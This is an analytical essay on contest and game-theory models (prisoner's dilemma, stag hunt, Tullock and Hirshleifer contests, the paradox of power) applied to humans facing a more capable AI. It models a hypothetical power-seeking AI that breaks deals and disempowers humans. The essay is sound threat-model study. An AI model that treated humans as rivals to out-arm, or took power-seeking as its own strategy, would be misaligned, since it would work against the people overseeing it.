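# Cooperating, competing or staying out against a more capable adversary

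## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

A party that faces a stronger rival over something they both want can compete for it, make a deal over it, or leave it alone. Economists, political scientists and biologists study this choice among firms, states and animals, often using game theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* describes the field as the study of how agents' choices combine into outcomes that perhaps none of them intended. Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers also study the choice, with humans as the weaker party and future AI systems as the stronger. Some of them expect a sufficiently capable AI to seek power whatever its other goals. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds this view partly true, though perhaps of limited use for prediction.

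That expectation suggests the pessimistic claim that a player who only partly wants power cannot beat one who wants nothing else, so the weaker or less driven side should cooperate or stay out. A player is totally motivated if it wants power so much that no other aim competes with it, and partially motivated if power is one of several aims, so that it gives way once pursuing power does enough harm to the others. A government that also wants its citizens fed, housed and alive has to spend money on them that it would need for the fight, while a rival that wants only power does not. Schmookler (2017), in *Better Human Story 5*, describes human history in similar terms, as a struggle in which humane cultures disappear if they generate too little power.

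Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, put rough numbers on the advantage in a passage quoted by a commenter on *Gradual Disempowerment*, an essay on how humans might lose control to AI bit by bit. Suppose an AI holds 1% of the world's resources and spends all of it on influencing the future, while humans hold 99% and spend a tenth of that. The AI then spends 1 unit against the humans' 9.9 and gets about 9% of the influence (Christiano rounds to 10%), which is nine times its share of resources but still far less than the humans get. Christiano calls this a one-time advantage and thinks the majority might recover some of it, for instance by taxing savers. The calculation assumes that influence is proportional to spending and that nobody can use 1% of the resources to destroy the owners of the other 99%. Under harsher rules, 1% might be enough. So "cannot beat" is too strong without saying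 which rules, and which gaps in strength, would make it true.

### Capability and motivation

Being weaker is different from being less motivated, but the two are easy to confuse. Capability is how efficiently a player turns resources into winning. Motivation is how much the player wants to win, which many models reduce to the stake, V, the value of winning to that player. Lawsuits include parties with every combination of high or low capability and high or low motivation.

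| | Wants little except to win | Has other things to care about |
|---|---|---|
| **More capable** | A large company whose whole business hangs on one patent | A large company facing a claim for a few thousand dollars |
| **Less capable** | A family fighting eviction from its only home | A tenant disputing a cleaning fee |

A family can get what it wants from a large company if the company would rather settle than pay its lawyers for another year. Being more capable and caring more about the outcome are separate advantages, and an AI system need not have both. A very capable system might care only mildly about power, although people who worry about AI usually picture one that is better at everything and wants one thing. A mediocre system might care about nothing but power.

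A little algebra shows how far one can stand in for the other. *Contest Models of War. The Paradox of Power*, a university lecture on war as a game, gives each side an expected reward equal to its chance of winning times the value of the prize, minus the cost of its effort. With p for the chance of winning, e for effort and c for the cost of a unit of effort:

expected reward = pV − ce

Dividing by c gives p(V/c) − e. Dividing by a positive number never changes which choice is best, so a player with V = 100 and c = 2 fights as hard as one with V = 50 and c = 1. The ratio V/c is the player's effective stake. In this model, a less skilled side can compensate by caring more about winning, so an outsider who sees only how hard each side fights cannot tell a less skilled player who cares more from a more skilled one who cares less.

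The ratio does not capture some kinds of capability. The lecture uses a separate term for fighting skill. A side whose effort counts for three times as much as its opponent's wins three times in four when both put in equal effort. Budgets also matter, because no player can spend more than it has. But in the lecture's basic model, the best reply to an opponent never costs more than a quarter of the prize, so wealth beyond that gives no advantage.

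### Three games

How hard to fight depends on what the other side will do, a kind of problem that game theory studies. Brilliant's *Game Theory*, an online introduction, starts with the prisoner's dilemma. Two prisoners choose separately whether to betray each other. If neither does, each serves one year; if both do, each serves two; if only one does, the betrayer goes free and the other serves three. Each prisoner serves a year less by betraying, whatever the other does, so both betray and serve two years. Their choices form a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only their own. An equilibrium can still be bad for every player, as it is here, since both prisoners would have served only one year if neither had betrayed.

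The tables below replace years in prison with payoffs, where higher is better and the weaker side's payoff comes first. For the first two games the numbers follow *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas* (2025), which sets the payoff for mutual cooperation at 3, for mutual defection at 1 and for cooperating alone at 0, and then varies what a lone defector gets between 1 and 5. Above 3, the game is a prisoner's dilemma:

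| Prisoner's dilemma | Stronger side holds back | Stronger side attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Weaker side holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Weaker side attacks** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Goodwill doesn't help the weaker side in this game, because the stronger side gets a higher payoff from attacking a peaceful neighbour (5) than from living beside it (3). The weaker side should therefore arm and expect an attack. The two sides can avoid this outcome only if the game changes, so that they meet repeatedly or someone enforces a treaty.

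If the lone attacker's payoff falls from 5 to 2, the game becomes a stag hunt. The name comes from a story about two hunters who can bring down a stag together or each catch a hare alone. A hunter who waits for the stag while the other chases hares goes hungry.

| Stag hunt | Stronger side holds back | Stronger side attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Weaker side holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Weaker side attacks** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

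Mutual peace and mutual attack are now both Nash equilibria, and reaching the better one takes trust and assurance, as *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) points out. With these payoffs, the weaker side should hold back if it thinks the stronger side is more likely than not to do the same. The threshold depends on the payoffs. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an online essay, describes a version of nuclear deterrence in which each side gets 0 if both refrain and loses 4 if both strike. If one side strikes first, it loses 2 to retaliation and its victim loses 5. In that game, a side should refrain if it thinks the chance that the other will refrain is greater than one in three.

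A weaker party in a stag hunt should focus on being believed and on checking on the other side. It is unclear whether humans could do that with an advanced AI. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models the two as players in a game of this kind, and finds that there is no peaceful equilibrium if the AI would gain at least as much from confrontation as from compliance. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) also uses a stag hunt, and finds that both sides lack assurance, because developers cannot read an AI's goals, while an AI has no reason to think that humans look after its welfare and no recourse if they break their word.

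*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) describes chicken as a game in which two cars face each other on a street. Each driver either goes straight at speed or slows down and steers around the other car. A crash is the worst outcome for both.

| Chicken | Stronger side yields | Stronger side stands firm |
|---|---|---|
| **Weaker side yields** | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| **Weaker side stands firm** | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

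In the table's equilibria, one side stands firm and the other yields. With these payoffs, a player should yield if it thinks the chance that its opponent will stand firm is above two thirds. Total motivation looks most useful in this game. If everybody believes a player is incapable of yielding, its opponent's best reply is to yield and take 1, so the player collects 5 without a fight. But a weak player can also collect the 5 if it first convinces the strong player that it will stand firm.

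A single probability can determine which game the parties are playing. The essay on the AI race considers two builders of superintelligence, where whoever wins may lose control of the system, with disaster for both. If winning is worth 1, disaster is worth −9, and p is the chance of losing control, then building alone is worth (1 − p) − 9p, or 1 − 10p. When p is below 10%, this is more than the 0 each builder gets from a mutual pause, so the race is a prisoner's dilemma. Above 10%, a mutual pause becomes an equilibrium and the race is a stag hunt.

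All three tables give both sides the same payoffs, which is odd for a contest between unequals. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of AI safety tests built on such games, defends the practice on the grounds that a regulator and a firm differ in power, yet each still has to decide whether to cooperate without knowing what the other will do. Equal payoffs are reasonable for studying uncertainty, but they leave out the case that should worry a weaker party most, in which strength changes what the stronger side prefers. Suppose the stronger side expects to win a war with few losses, so that war is worth 4 to it, an unresisted attack 5 and peace still 3. It will attack whatever the weaker side does, so reassuring it won't help. Game theorists call this ordering deadlock, and the essay on the AI race notes that a favoured racer can be in deadlock while its rival is not. The weaker side can then only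 compare its own payoffs from resisting and from submitting. It should resist if its payoffs are those of the prisoner's dilemma or the stag hunt (1 for resisting, 0 for submitting), and submit if they are those of chicken (0 for resisting, 1 for submitting).

### What each strategy requires of the opponent

The weaker side can compete only against an opponent it has some chance of beating, though it need not be the favourite. A one-in-five chance at a prize worth 100 justifies effort worth up to 20, provided that the loser gives up nothing else. If the loser also forfeits its safety, that risk lowers the limit considerably.

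Cooperation requires that the weaker side can hold its opponent to a deal, even when both sides want one. The lecture on contests gives the example of two nations that would both prefer no war. If one spends nothing on arms, the other can take almost the whole prize with any small effort, so an agreement to disarm is not self-enforcing. Holding a party to a deal is harder still when it expects to be much stronger next year and would then gain by breaking its word.

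Refusal means declining to compete for the prize, which is different from losing, surrendering after a fight, or bargaining for a share. Its value depends on the outside option, which is what a player gets by staying out, and on whether the winner will leave that alone. A neutral country can sit out a war between its neighbours if neither needs its ports or roads. Humans who declined to compete with an AI for power would still be living on land and using energy that the AI might want.

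The claim's premise undercuts its advice. A totally motivated opponent has, by definition, no other aim that competes with power. Such an opponent will break a deal as soon as breaking it brings more power than keeping it, and will leave a bystander alone only while the bystander has nothing worth the trouble of taking. If the opponent is like that, "cooperate or stay out" is not a safe default, and the weaker side has to ask whether fear of retaliation or indifference would restrain the opponent. If the opponent has other aims, a deal is easier to keep, but then the premise is false.

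### Ways of wanting power only partly

Models represent partial motivation in several ways, and the choice among them affects the answer. The simplest way is to give the player a smaller stake. If the player values the prize at 50 and its rival values it at 100, the player puts less into the fight and wins less often, but still wins sometimes.

Less endurance is a different handicap. In a contest won by whoever holds out longer, a partially motivated player has a point at which it will quit, while a totally motivated one may never quit. Even a modest difference in motivation can decide the outcome, especially if the other side knows about it.

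A third possibility is that each additional share of the prize is worth less to a player than the one before. Suppose a player values a share at the square root of its size. Half of the prize is then worth about 71% as much to it as the whole, so it much prefers a certain half to a coin toss for everything. A player that values all shares equally would be indifferent between the two. Diminishing value makes a player easier to satisfy, which can help in bargaining but can also invite exploitation.

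Fatigue raises the cost of fighting without changing the value of the prize. If costs rise with the square of effort, doubling effort quadruples the cost. A player whose costs rise faster than its rival's may match the rival in a short contest but fall behind in a long one.

Some authors instead use "cooperation" to mean concern for the other party. Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a blogger's reply to a gloomy essay on competition, argues that niceness can triumph if players are assumed to be 95% selfish rather than 100%. That may well be right about people who deal with each other as rough equals, but it does not apply to an opponent who is entirely selfish.

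### Kinds of evidence

Formal models can show whether a conclusion follows from its assumptions, and one sound counterexample is enough to refute a claim that something is impossible, but no model can establish that its own assumptions describe the world. Laboratory experiments show how real people depart from the equilibrium in unequal contests with controlled rules, but usually the sums are small and the opponents are no cleverer than the participants. *GT-HarmBench* and *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* provide a newer kind of evidence by testing AI systems in games like the three above. Such tests can detect a disposition to attack or to cooperate in today's systems, but a system may behave differently when the stakes are real, and its successors may behave differently again. History provides cases with real stakes, including some in which the weaker side won or was left in peace. It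 is also the hardest evidence to interpret, because motivation and capability changed together in most wars and no war can be rerun to separate their effects. The adversaries were also all human, so they got tired and cared about things besides the conflict.

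## Contest models and how much the wish to win counts

Economists often model a fight over a prize as a lottery in which effort buys the tickets. Most of them start from a version that the economist Gordon Tullock published in 1980 to study rent-seeking, the effort that firms and lobbies spend on winning privileges. Each side's chance of winning, p, is its own effort, x, divided by the total:

p₁ = x₁ / (x₁ + x₂)

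Both sides pay for their effort whether they win or lose, so with stake V and unit cost c:

payoff = pV − cx

Partial motivation here simply means a smaller V.

The equilibrium takes a few lines of algebra. One more unit of effort raises side 1's chance by x₂/(x₁ + x₂)². Side 1 keeps adding effort until that gain, multiplied by V₁, equals the unit cost c₁, and side 2 does the same. Writing v for the effective stake V/c:

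x₂/(x₁ + x₂)² = 1/v₁ and x₁/(x₁ + x₂)² = 1/v₂

Dividing the second equation by the first gives x₁/x₂ = v₁/v₂. The efforts stand in the same ratio as the effective stakes, so

p₁ = v₁ / (v₁ + v₂)

The first equation also gives side 1's spending, c₁x₁ = V₁p₁(1 − p₁). Subtracting that from V₁p₁ leaves a payoff of V₁p₁², the stake times the square of the chance of winning. Díaz-García, Paarporn and Marden (2026), in *Incentive Design in Competitive Resource Allocation*, derive the efforts for any number of players and find that they depend only on each player's ratio of cost to stake. (The payoff formula they print comes to Vp instead of Vp², because it omits the cost of effort.)

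Suppose humans have a stake of 1 and a unit cost of 1, and face an adversary that both wants to win more and is more capable, with a stake of 2 and a unit cost of 1/2. Dividing stake by unit cost gives effective stakes of 1 and 4. Humans put in 0.16 units of effort and the adversary 0.64, so humans win 20% of the time. Their expected winnings are 0.20 and their effort costs 0.16, which leaves them 0.04, or 4% of their stake. The adversary keeps 64% of its stake. Costs use up a fraction 1 − p of each side's expected winnings, where p is that side's chance of winning, which comes to 80% for humans and 20% for the adversary.

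So the weaker and less driven side can win here, but it should accept any safe alternative worth more than 0.04.

### Trading skill for desire

Capability and motivation can substitute for each other, so a side that cares less about winning can compensate by being more capable. Suppose a player has a quarter of its rival's stake but eight times the capability, meaning that its unit cost is an eighth of the rival's. Its effective stake is then twice its rival's, and it wins two times in three. *Asymmetries in Rent-Seeking* (Dari-Mattiacci, Langlais and colleagues, 2013), a survey of contests between unequal players, reports the same substitution in a model that represents capability as the return on extra effort.

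In the worked example, humans could raise their chance of winning from 20% to 33% either by doubling their stake or by halving their unit cost. Both changes raise their effort to 0.44 units, which costs 0.44 at the old unit cost and 0.22 at the new one. Greater determination therefore gives humans the same chance as a lower unit cost, but at twice the total cost.

Nti (1999), in *Rent-Seeking with Asymmetric Valuations*, shows that when the underdog values the prize more, both players fight harder. If humans double their stake, the adversary's effort rises from 0.64 to 0.89. When the favourite values the prize more, the underdog fights less hard. If the adversary's effective stake rises from 4 to 9, human effort drops from 0.16 to 0.09, their chance of winning halves to 10%, and their payoff falls to 1% of their stake.

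Total motivation is the extreme case. As the adversary's stake grows without limit, humans' chance of winning shrinks towards zero, though it stays positive for any finite stake. The adversary's effort never rises above 1 unit, because humans resist so little that more effort would be wasted.

A leader can also make followers want to win more, and one who doesn't bear the costs of the fight has a reason to do so beyond what is good for them. Díaz-García and colleagues study a coordinator who decides how much each of two subordinates gains from beating a common opponent. In their numerical example, every player values the prize at 1, the opponent's unit cost is 9, and the subordinates' unit costs are 10 and 3. With equal rewards, the subordinates together win about 82% of the prize. The coordinator's best scheme gives the less efficient subordinate a larger reward and raises their share to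 91%. But their costs, which the coordinator's objective ignores, rise from 0.28 to 0.49, so the team's net payoff falls from 0.54 to 0.42.

Adding a third player can change the advice from competing to staying out. Humans always put in some effort against one adversary, but they put in none against two rival adversaries that each have an effective stake of 4. Díaz-García and colleagues show that the weakest of three players drops out if its ratio of cost to stake is at least the sum of the other two ratios. Here the humans' ratio is 1, and the adversaries' ratios are 1/4 each, which sum to 1/2.

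### Decisiveness

In Tullock's basic lottery, twice the effort gives twice the chance. Other contests reward a lead more or less sharply, and economists represent this by raising each effort to a power r:

p₁ = x₁ʳ / (x₁ʳ + x₂ʳ)

When r is low, luck matters a great deal. When r is high, a modest lead nearly settles the matter. The efforts still stand in the ratio of the effective stakes, so p₁ = v₁ʳ/(v₁ʳ + v₂ʳ), and the payoff becomes Vp[1 − r(1 − p)]. With effective stakes of 1 and 4, the results are:

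| Decisiveness r | Humans' chance of winning | Humans' gain after costs, as a share of their stake | Adversary's gain after costs, as a share of its stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 22% | 56% |
| 1 | 20% | 4% | 64% |
| 1.19 | 16% | about 0 | 68% |
| No limit (highest effort always wins) | 12.5% | 0 | 75% |

Raising r from 0.5 to 1 cuts humans' gain by more than four fifths, although neither side's skill or desire changes. A weaker party should therefore care a lot about how noisy the contest is.

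The table skips from 1.19 to the limit because there is no pure equilibrium, in which each side picks one fixed effort, between those values. Above about 1.19, humans would lose by fighting at the level the formula gives, so they would rather withdraw. But if they withdrew, the adversary would cut its effort to almost nothing, and humans would then do better to come back. Since no pair of fixed efforts is stable, at least one side has to choose its effort at random, which game theorists call a mixed strategy.

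Where this happens depends on how unequal the sides are. Dari-Mattiacci and colleagues show that neither side's chance of winning can exceed 1/r in a pure equilibrium. Two equal players reach that cap only at r = 2. *The Complexity of Tullock Contests* (2024) proves that no pure equilibrium exists when r is above 2 for every contestant, but Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1994) show in *The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2* that a symmetric mixed-strategy equilibrium does. Fan, Kuang and Lu (2026) find in *Generalized Multidimensional Contests with Asymmetric Players* that a pure equilibrium always exists in a single battle when r is at most 1, however unequal the players' costs.

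Fan and colleagues mainly study players who fight several battles at once. They ask how an organiser who wants as much total effort as possible should base the prize on the number of battles each side wins. One rule they consider gives the whole prize to whoever wins most of the battles. The weaker side does worse under that rule than in a single battle, because a small disadvantage in each battle adds up. At r = 0.5, humans win a single battle one time in three and keep 22% of their stake. If the prize depends on the best of three such battles, humans have a 26% chance of winning it under the paper's formulas and gain 11%, half as much as from a single battle.

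### When the highest effort always wins

As r grows without limit, the contest becomes an all-pay auction, in which the highest bidder takes the prize and everybody pays what they bid. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1996), in *The all-pay auction with complete information*, note that economists use this auction to model lobbying, research races and political campaigns. They divide each player's valuation by its cost of effort, so the effective stake again depends on both motivation and ability. They credit the equilibrium for unequal players to Hillman and Riley (1989), in *Politically Contestable Rents and Transfers*.

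In that equilibrium, with effective stakes of 1 for humans and 4 for the adversary, the adversary picks its effort uniformly at random between 0 and 1. It has no reason to go above 1, since humans will never exert more effort than the prize is worth to them. Humans stay out with probability (4 − 1)/4 = 3/4. Otherwise they pick their effort the same way as the adversary and win half the time, so their overall chance of winning is 1/8. Their average effort is also 1/8, so their expected net gain is zero.

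Humans are then indifferent between this strategy and staying out for good, but their choice matters to the adversary. If it knew that they would never bid, it could win with a bid near zero, whereas the possibility that they will bid makes it put in half a unit on average.

Hillman and Riley use differences in how much contenders value the prize to explain why few parties actively lobby over a given policy, and why they spend so little compared with what is at stake. Weaker contenders may want the prize but spend little because they know they would lose.

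### Ratios and differences

In every contest so far, the outcome depends on the ratio of efforts, except in the all-pay limit, where it depends only on which effort is larger. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, argues that the ratio form can produce neither peace nor one-sided submission. Peace fails because if both sides spend nothing and share the prize equally, either can take all of it with the smallest possible effort, so one of them will. Submission fails because, as explained above, a side facing no resistance cuts its effort to almost nothing, which gives its opponent a reason to compete again.

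Hirshleifer's alternative is a contest success function based on the difference between the efforts:

p₁ = 1 / (1 + exp[k(x₂ − x₁)])

Here exp is the exponential function and k is the sensitivity of the outcome to a lead. In this form, an advantage of 100 soldiers has the same effect whether the armies number 10,100 and 10,000 or 200 and 100. More importantly, a side that commits no resources still has some chance of winning, or keeps some share of the prize.

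With k = 0.04 and a unit cost of 1, both sides stay at peace if neither stake is above 4/k = 100. Hirshleifer also works through stakes of 400 and 100, the same four-to-one ratio as the worked example. The stronger side spends about 66 and gets 93.3% of the prize. The weaker side spends nothing and keeps 6.7%, which is more than the 4% it would net by fighting in the basic ratio contest. If it matched the stronger side's 66, it would win half of a prize it values at 100 and lose 16 overall.

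The outcome no longer depends only on the ratio of effective stakes, but also on the size of the prize. Stakes of 100 and 25, also at four to one, produce peace. With stakes of 4,000 and 1,000, submission breaks down, because the weaker side would gain by outspending the stronger side, which would spend only about 127 against a rival that didn't resist.

Hirshleifer argues that surrender can make sense even to a totally unappeasable opponent, because finding and extracting every last spoil takes so much effort that the victor may leave some behind. This is the best case in these models for giving way to such an opponent, and it depends on the loser actually keeping that share. By his account, the difference form suits conflicts with refuges and imperfect information, in which the winner gets tired and distracted, while the ratio form suits an open battlefield with full information and weapons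 that stay fully effective. A conflict with an AI that did not tire and could see most of what humans were doing would be closer to the ratio form. The formula also assumes an even split in peacetime, which a stronger side might not accept.

Whether a side submits also depends on the cost of effort. Hirshleifer assumes a constant unit cost. Goel and Goyal (2023), in *Optimal tie-breaking rules*, find that both sides fight, with efforts in proportion to their stakes, when costs rise with the square of effort and the outcome is not too sensitive to a lead.

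### Peace, submission, insurgency and war

Hirshleifer left the cases in which players randomise for later work. Ewerhart (2021), in *A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest*, solves them for a broad class of difference-form contests and proves that each contest has exactly one equilibrium, which belongs to one of four types. Each side's stake, fighting ability and cost again combine into a single number.

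| Type | What the sides do | When it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| **Peace** | Neither spends anything | Neither stake is above a threshold that rises with the noise |
| **Submission** | Only the stronger side spends | The stronger side's stake is above the threshold, and the weaker side's is low enough by comparison |
| **Insurgency** | The stronger side keeps up a steady effort; the weaker side mostly does nothing but sometimes strikes with greater force | The weaker side's stake is too high for submission, but still far below the stronger side's |
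| **War** | Both sides vary their efforts at random | Both stakes are above the threshold, and neither is far enough ahead |

In an insurgency, greater resolve can help the weaker side win more often and do its opponent a lot of damage, yet leave the weaker side no better off. Suppose that in Hirshleifer's example the weaker side's stake rises from 100 to 150, while the stronger side's stays at 400. By Ewerhart's formulas, the stronger side now has to keep up an effort of about 79, and the weaker side strikes with an effort of about 112 roughly 19% of the time. The weaker side's overall chance of winning rises from 6.7% to about 18%, but its payoff falls slightly, from 6.7 to 6.0, even though it values the prize more. The stronger side's payoff falls from 307 to about 249.

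When the stronger side has more at stake, attacks become rarer but no smaller. As its stake falls, insurgency can turn into war, for instance because the stronger side begins to benefit from withdrawing occasionally.

Ewerhart also traces how one type turns into another. If only one side becomes more able, peace can give way to submission, as in the Spanish and Portuguese conquest of the Americas. If fighting becomes cheaper for the weaker side, submission can turn into insurgency and then war. He gives the fur trade, which let Native Americans afford firearms, as a possible example. A large enough technological advance by one side can also end a war by forcing the other to submit, and he mentions the atomic bomb. He offers these cases as illustrations, not tests. He concludes that better weapons tend to turn peace into conflict, and reports that he had much more trouble finding a conflict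 that military technology had ended peacefully.

### Destruction, repetition and different prizes

In these models, fighting uses up effort but leaves the prize intact. If a fight destroyed half of the prize however much effort each side made, both sides' stakes would halve. Humans in the worked example would still win 20% of the time, but their gain would drop from 0.04 to 0.02. Ewerhart mentions the political scientist James Fearon's argument that destruction always makes war wasteful in hindsight, and the reply that leaders may benefit from a war without suffering its harms. The models also don't require either side to divide its resources between arming and producing, and their players never overspend, though people in laboratory contests often do.

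Each contest happens once, so neither side can wear the other down, use an early victory to help win the next contest, or build a reputation for retaliating. Ewerhart shows that two sides who keep adjusting to each other's past efforts end up at his equilibrium, but these players don't consider how their choices will affect what the opponent does later.

The players also cannot trade. Dari-Mattiacci and colleagues add a market in which the winner can sell the prize to a loser who values it more. Both sides then compete for the resale price, and the advantage in motivation disappears. In the worked example, only the two-to-one difference in unit cost would remain, so humans would win a third of the time. At a resale price of 1.5, they would gain about 0.17, four times as much as without trade. Such a market requires that the prize can be transferred and that the buyer pays, which is doubtful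 if the prize is power over the buyer.

Finally, these models assume that both sides want the same thing and differ only in how much they want it. If an AI wanted computing power and humans wanted to stay alive and govern themselves, a model with a single prize would leave out any division that might satisfy both. It could also give the wrong value for the human stake, which is the difference between winning and losing and so depends on what the loser keeps. People who would lose only some influence have a small stake, and the many other things they care about make them less willing to fight. If losing power meant losing all of those things too, they would have as much reason to fight as a player who wanted only power.

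## Models in which both sides divide resources between arming and producing

In the contests above, the prize exists before anyone fights for it. In other models, the two sides fight over what they produce, and neither can use the resources it puts into weapons for production. A side that arms more then gets a larger share of a smaller total. In *The Paradox of Power*, Hirshleifer (1991) uses such a model to explain why poorer or smaller combatants often improve their position relative to richer ones.

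Each side splits its resources, R₁ or R₂, between fighting effort, F, and production. In the simplest version, a unit of productive effort makes a unit of output, all output goes into a common pool, and fighting decides how the sides share it. Writing R for R₁ + R₂:

output = R − F₁ − F₂

side 1's share: p₁ = F₁ / (F₁ + F₂)

side 1's income = p₁(R − F₁ − F₂) = p₁R − F₁

The last line is the payoff from Tullock's basic lottery, with a unit cost of 1 and everything that both sides own as the prize. Both sides have the same effective stake, R, so in equilibrium each gets half of the output and puts Rp(1 − p) = R/4 into arms. This is a quarter of the total resources, however unequal the two sides' initial shares.

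Suppose one side has 140 units of resources and the other has 60. Each puts 50 into arms, which leaves 90 and 10 for production. Together they produce 100, and each side gets 50. The richer side has put 36% of its resources into arms, and the poorer side 83%.

The poorer side fights harder because it has less to lose by not producing. Suppose both sides began by putting a quarter of their resources into arms, 35 units for the richer side and 15 for the poorer. Output would be 150, of which the poorer side would get 30%. If it moved one more unit from production to arms, it would lose its 30% share of that unit, or 0.3, and gain about 2.1 from a larger share of the rest. The richer side would lose 0.7 and gain about 0.9 from the same move.

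Hirshleifer calls this the paradox of power. In this example, the poorer side gains only relative to the richer side. If each side could safely keep what it made, the richer would have 140 and the poorer 60, so fighting leaves them worse off by 90 and 10 respectively. Both would sign a treaty that secured their property if someone could enforce it.

### When the paradox fails

*Economics of Conflict* (Garfinkel and Skaperdas, 2006), a survey of this literature, gives the equilibrium for other levels of decisiveness, r. Each side puts an amount equal to r/(r + 1) of the two sides' average resources into arms, as long as the poorer side has more than r/(r + 2) of what the richer side has. With 140 and 60 units, this condition holds while r is below 1.5. Above 1.5, the poorer side puts everything into arms and still has fewer than the richer side.

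| Decisiveness r | Richer side's arms | Poorer side's arms | Output | Richer side gets | Poorer side gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33 | 33 | 133 | 67 | 67 |
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 1.5 | 60 | 60 | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 66 | 60 | 74 | 41 | 33 |
| 4 | 75 | 60 | 65 | 46 | 19 |

At r = 0.5 the poorer side gets more than the 60 it could have made alone, so it would refuse the treaty. At r = 2 it gets less than the richer side, but its 45% share of output is still well above its 30% share of resources. Hirshleifer finds that the richer side gains relative to its rival only when decisiveness is high enough (above about 3.8 in this example).

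At r = 1, a side that owns less than a quarter of the total resources, R, is too poor to reach the equilibrium effort. It then puts everything into arming, and the richer side's best reply is to arm with √(R × R₂) − R₂, where R₂ is what the poorer side owns. If the sides own 180 and 20 units, the richer side arms with 43 and gets 94, while the poorer side gets 43. The payoffs are no longer equal, but the poorer side still gets more than twice what it could have produced alone.

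The same formula can be applied to Christiano's example of an AI with 1% of the world's resources. Christiano assumed how much each side devotes to influence, but his figures are close to the equilibrium in this model. The side with 1 unit of resources puts all of it into arms, the side with 99 puts in 9, and the smaller side gets 10% of the output. Humans stop at 9 because arming further would lose them more output than it would win. The paradox of power helps the poorer side, which could at first be the AI.

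Resources matter more if the two sides' work is complementary, so that each makes the other's more valuable. Heley (2022), in *The Paradox of Power*, a reworking of Hirshleifer's equations, sets out the general production function:

output = A(E₁^(1/s) + E₂^(1/s))^s

Here E is productive effort, A is overall productivity and s measures complementarity, with s = 1 for the simple version above. If s is 2 and decisiveness is 1, the side with 140 units puts about 54 into arms and the side with 60 puts in about 38. The richer side's share rises from 50% to 58.5%, still less than its 70% of resources. Garfinkel and Skaperdas note that aversion to risk also makes the richer side more likely to win. A has no effect on arming, because technical progress that doubles everyone's output doubles both the value of fighting over it and the output lost to each unit of arms.

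### An adversary that also fights better

Now suppose that each unit of the richer side's fighting effort counts for b units of the poorer side's. Skaperdas and Vaidya (2025), in *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets*, use an equivalent term for better military technology or favourable geography. With the adversary as side 1 and decisiveness 1:

p₁ = bF₁ / (bF₁ + F₂)

Each side adds arms until the proportional gain in its share equals the proportional loss of output:

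(1 − p₁)/F₁ = 1/output and p₁/F₂ = 1/output

Dividing one condition by the other gives F₂/F₁ = p₁/(1 − p₁). The success function itself gives p₁/(1 − p₁) = bF₁/F₂. Putting the two together:

p₁/(1 − p₁) = √b and F₂/F₁ = √b

In the production model, an adversary with four times the fighting skill gets two thirds of the output, rather than the four fifths it would get if both sides fought equally hard. The weaker side fights twice as hard as its adversary because it gets only a third of whatever it produces. *Contest Models of War. The Paradox of Power* presents a version in which two nations fight over an outside prize of fixed size. Both put in equal effort, and a nation with four times the skill wins four times in five.

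That extra effort is expensive. The two sides together always arm with half of all resources, and the weaker side's part of this grows with the adversary's skill:

| Adversary's skill b | Adversary's share of output | Weaker side's arms, as a share of all resources | Adversary's arms, as a share of all resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 4 | 67% | 33% | 17% |
| 9 | 75% | 37.5% | 12.5% |
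| 100 | 91% | 45% | 5% |

A weaker side that owns less than the figure in the third column cannot arm as much as it needs to. Suppose the adversary has 120 units and fourfold skill, and the weaker side has 80 units. The weaker side arms with 67 units and gets 33 units of output, while the adversary arms with 33 and gets 67. If they start with 140 and 60 units instead, the weaker side still needs 67, so it puts all 60 into arms and gets 31% of the output, slightly less than a third. The drop is steeper for a side that starts with 20 units against 180, whose share falls from 32% to 16% when the adversary has fourfold skill.

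Garfinkel and Skaperdas point out that the defender usually has the advantage when both sides have the same weapons. So an adversary with much better weapons might have a lower b when it has to attack than its weapons alone would give it.

### When one side arms, or neither

As in the contests above, the ratio formula rules out peace. The economist Stergios Skaperdas dropped that feature in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Power in the Absence of Property Rights* (1992). He finds that two parties can avoid conflict even when they meet only once, and that they can cooperate while one dominates the other. Depending on how effective arms are and how productive each side is, neither side arms, one does, or both do.

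Hirshleifer's difference formula, in which k measures how much a lead in arms matters, can illustrate all three outcomes. If nobody is armed, the two sides split the output evenly. The first unit of arms raises a side's share by k/4 and costs it half of what that unit would have produced. A side that makes β units of output from each unit of resources therefore starts to arm if

(k/4) × output > β/2

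The less productive side meets this condition first, because its arms cost it less output. In the terms used for contests, it has a lower unit cost and so a larger effective stake. Suppose both sides have 100 units of resources, but one makes two units of output from each and the other makes one:

| Sensitivity k | Productive side's arms | Less productive side's arms | Output | Productive side gets | Less productive side gets |
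|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0 | 0 | 300 | 150 | 150 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 44 | 256 | 100 | 156 |
| 0.02 | 38 | 73 | 150 | 50 | 100 |

In the middle row, the productive side makes 200 of the 256 units and keeps 100. It doesn't fight back because it would lose more output by arming than it would recover. The peace in the top row is fragile in another way, since it depends on arms being nearly useless and on the productive side accepting an even split of output that it mostly produced.

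Garfinkel and Skaperdas connect this inverse relation between productivity and power with a long period of history when kings, lords and knights lived more by coercion than by production. This pattern fits the model but does not test it, because these rulers usually had better weapons and organisation as well as less productive work to give up.

### Wanting power for its own sake

All the players so far want output and arm only to get more of it. In these models, a partially motivated player is one with another use for the resources it could spend on fighting. A totally motivated player would care only about its share of output, not the total, so it would put everything into arms.

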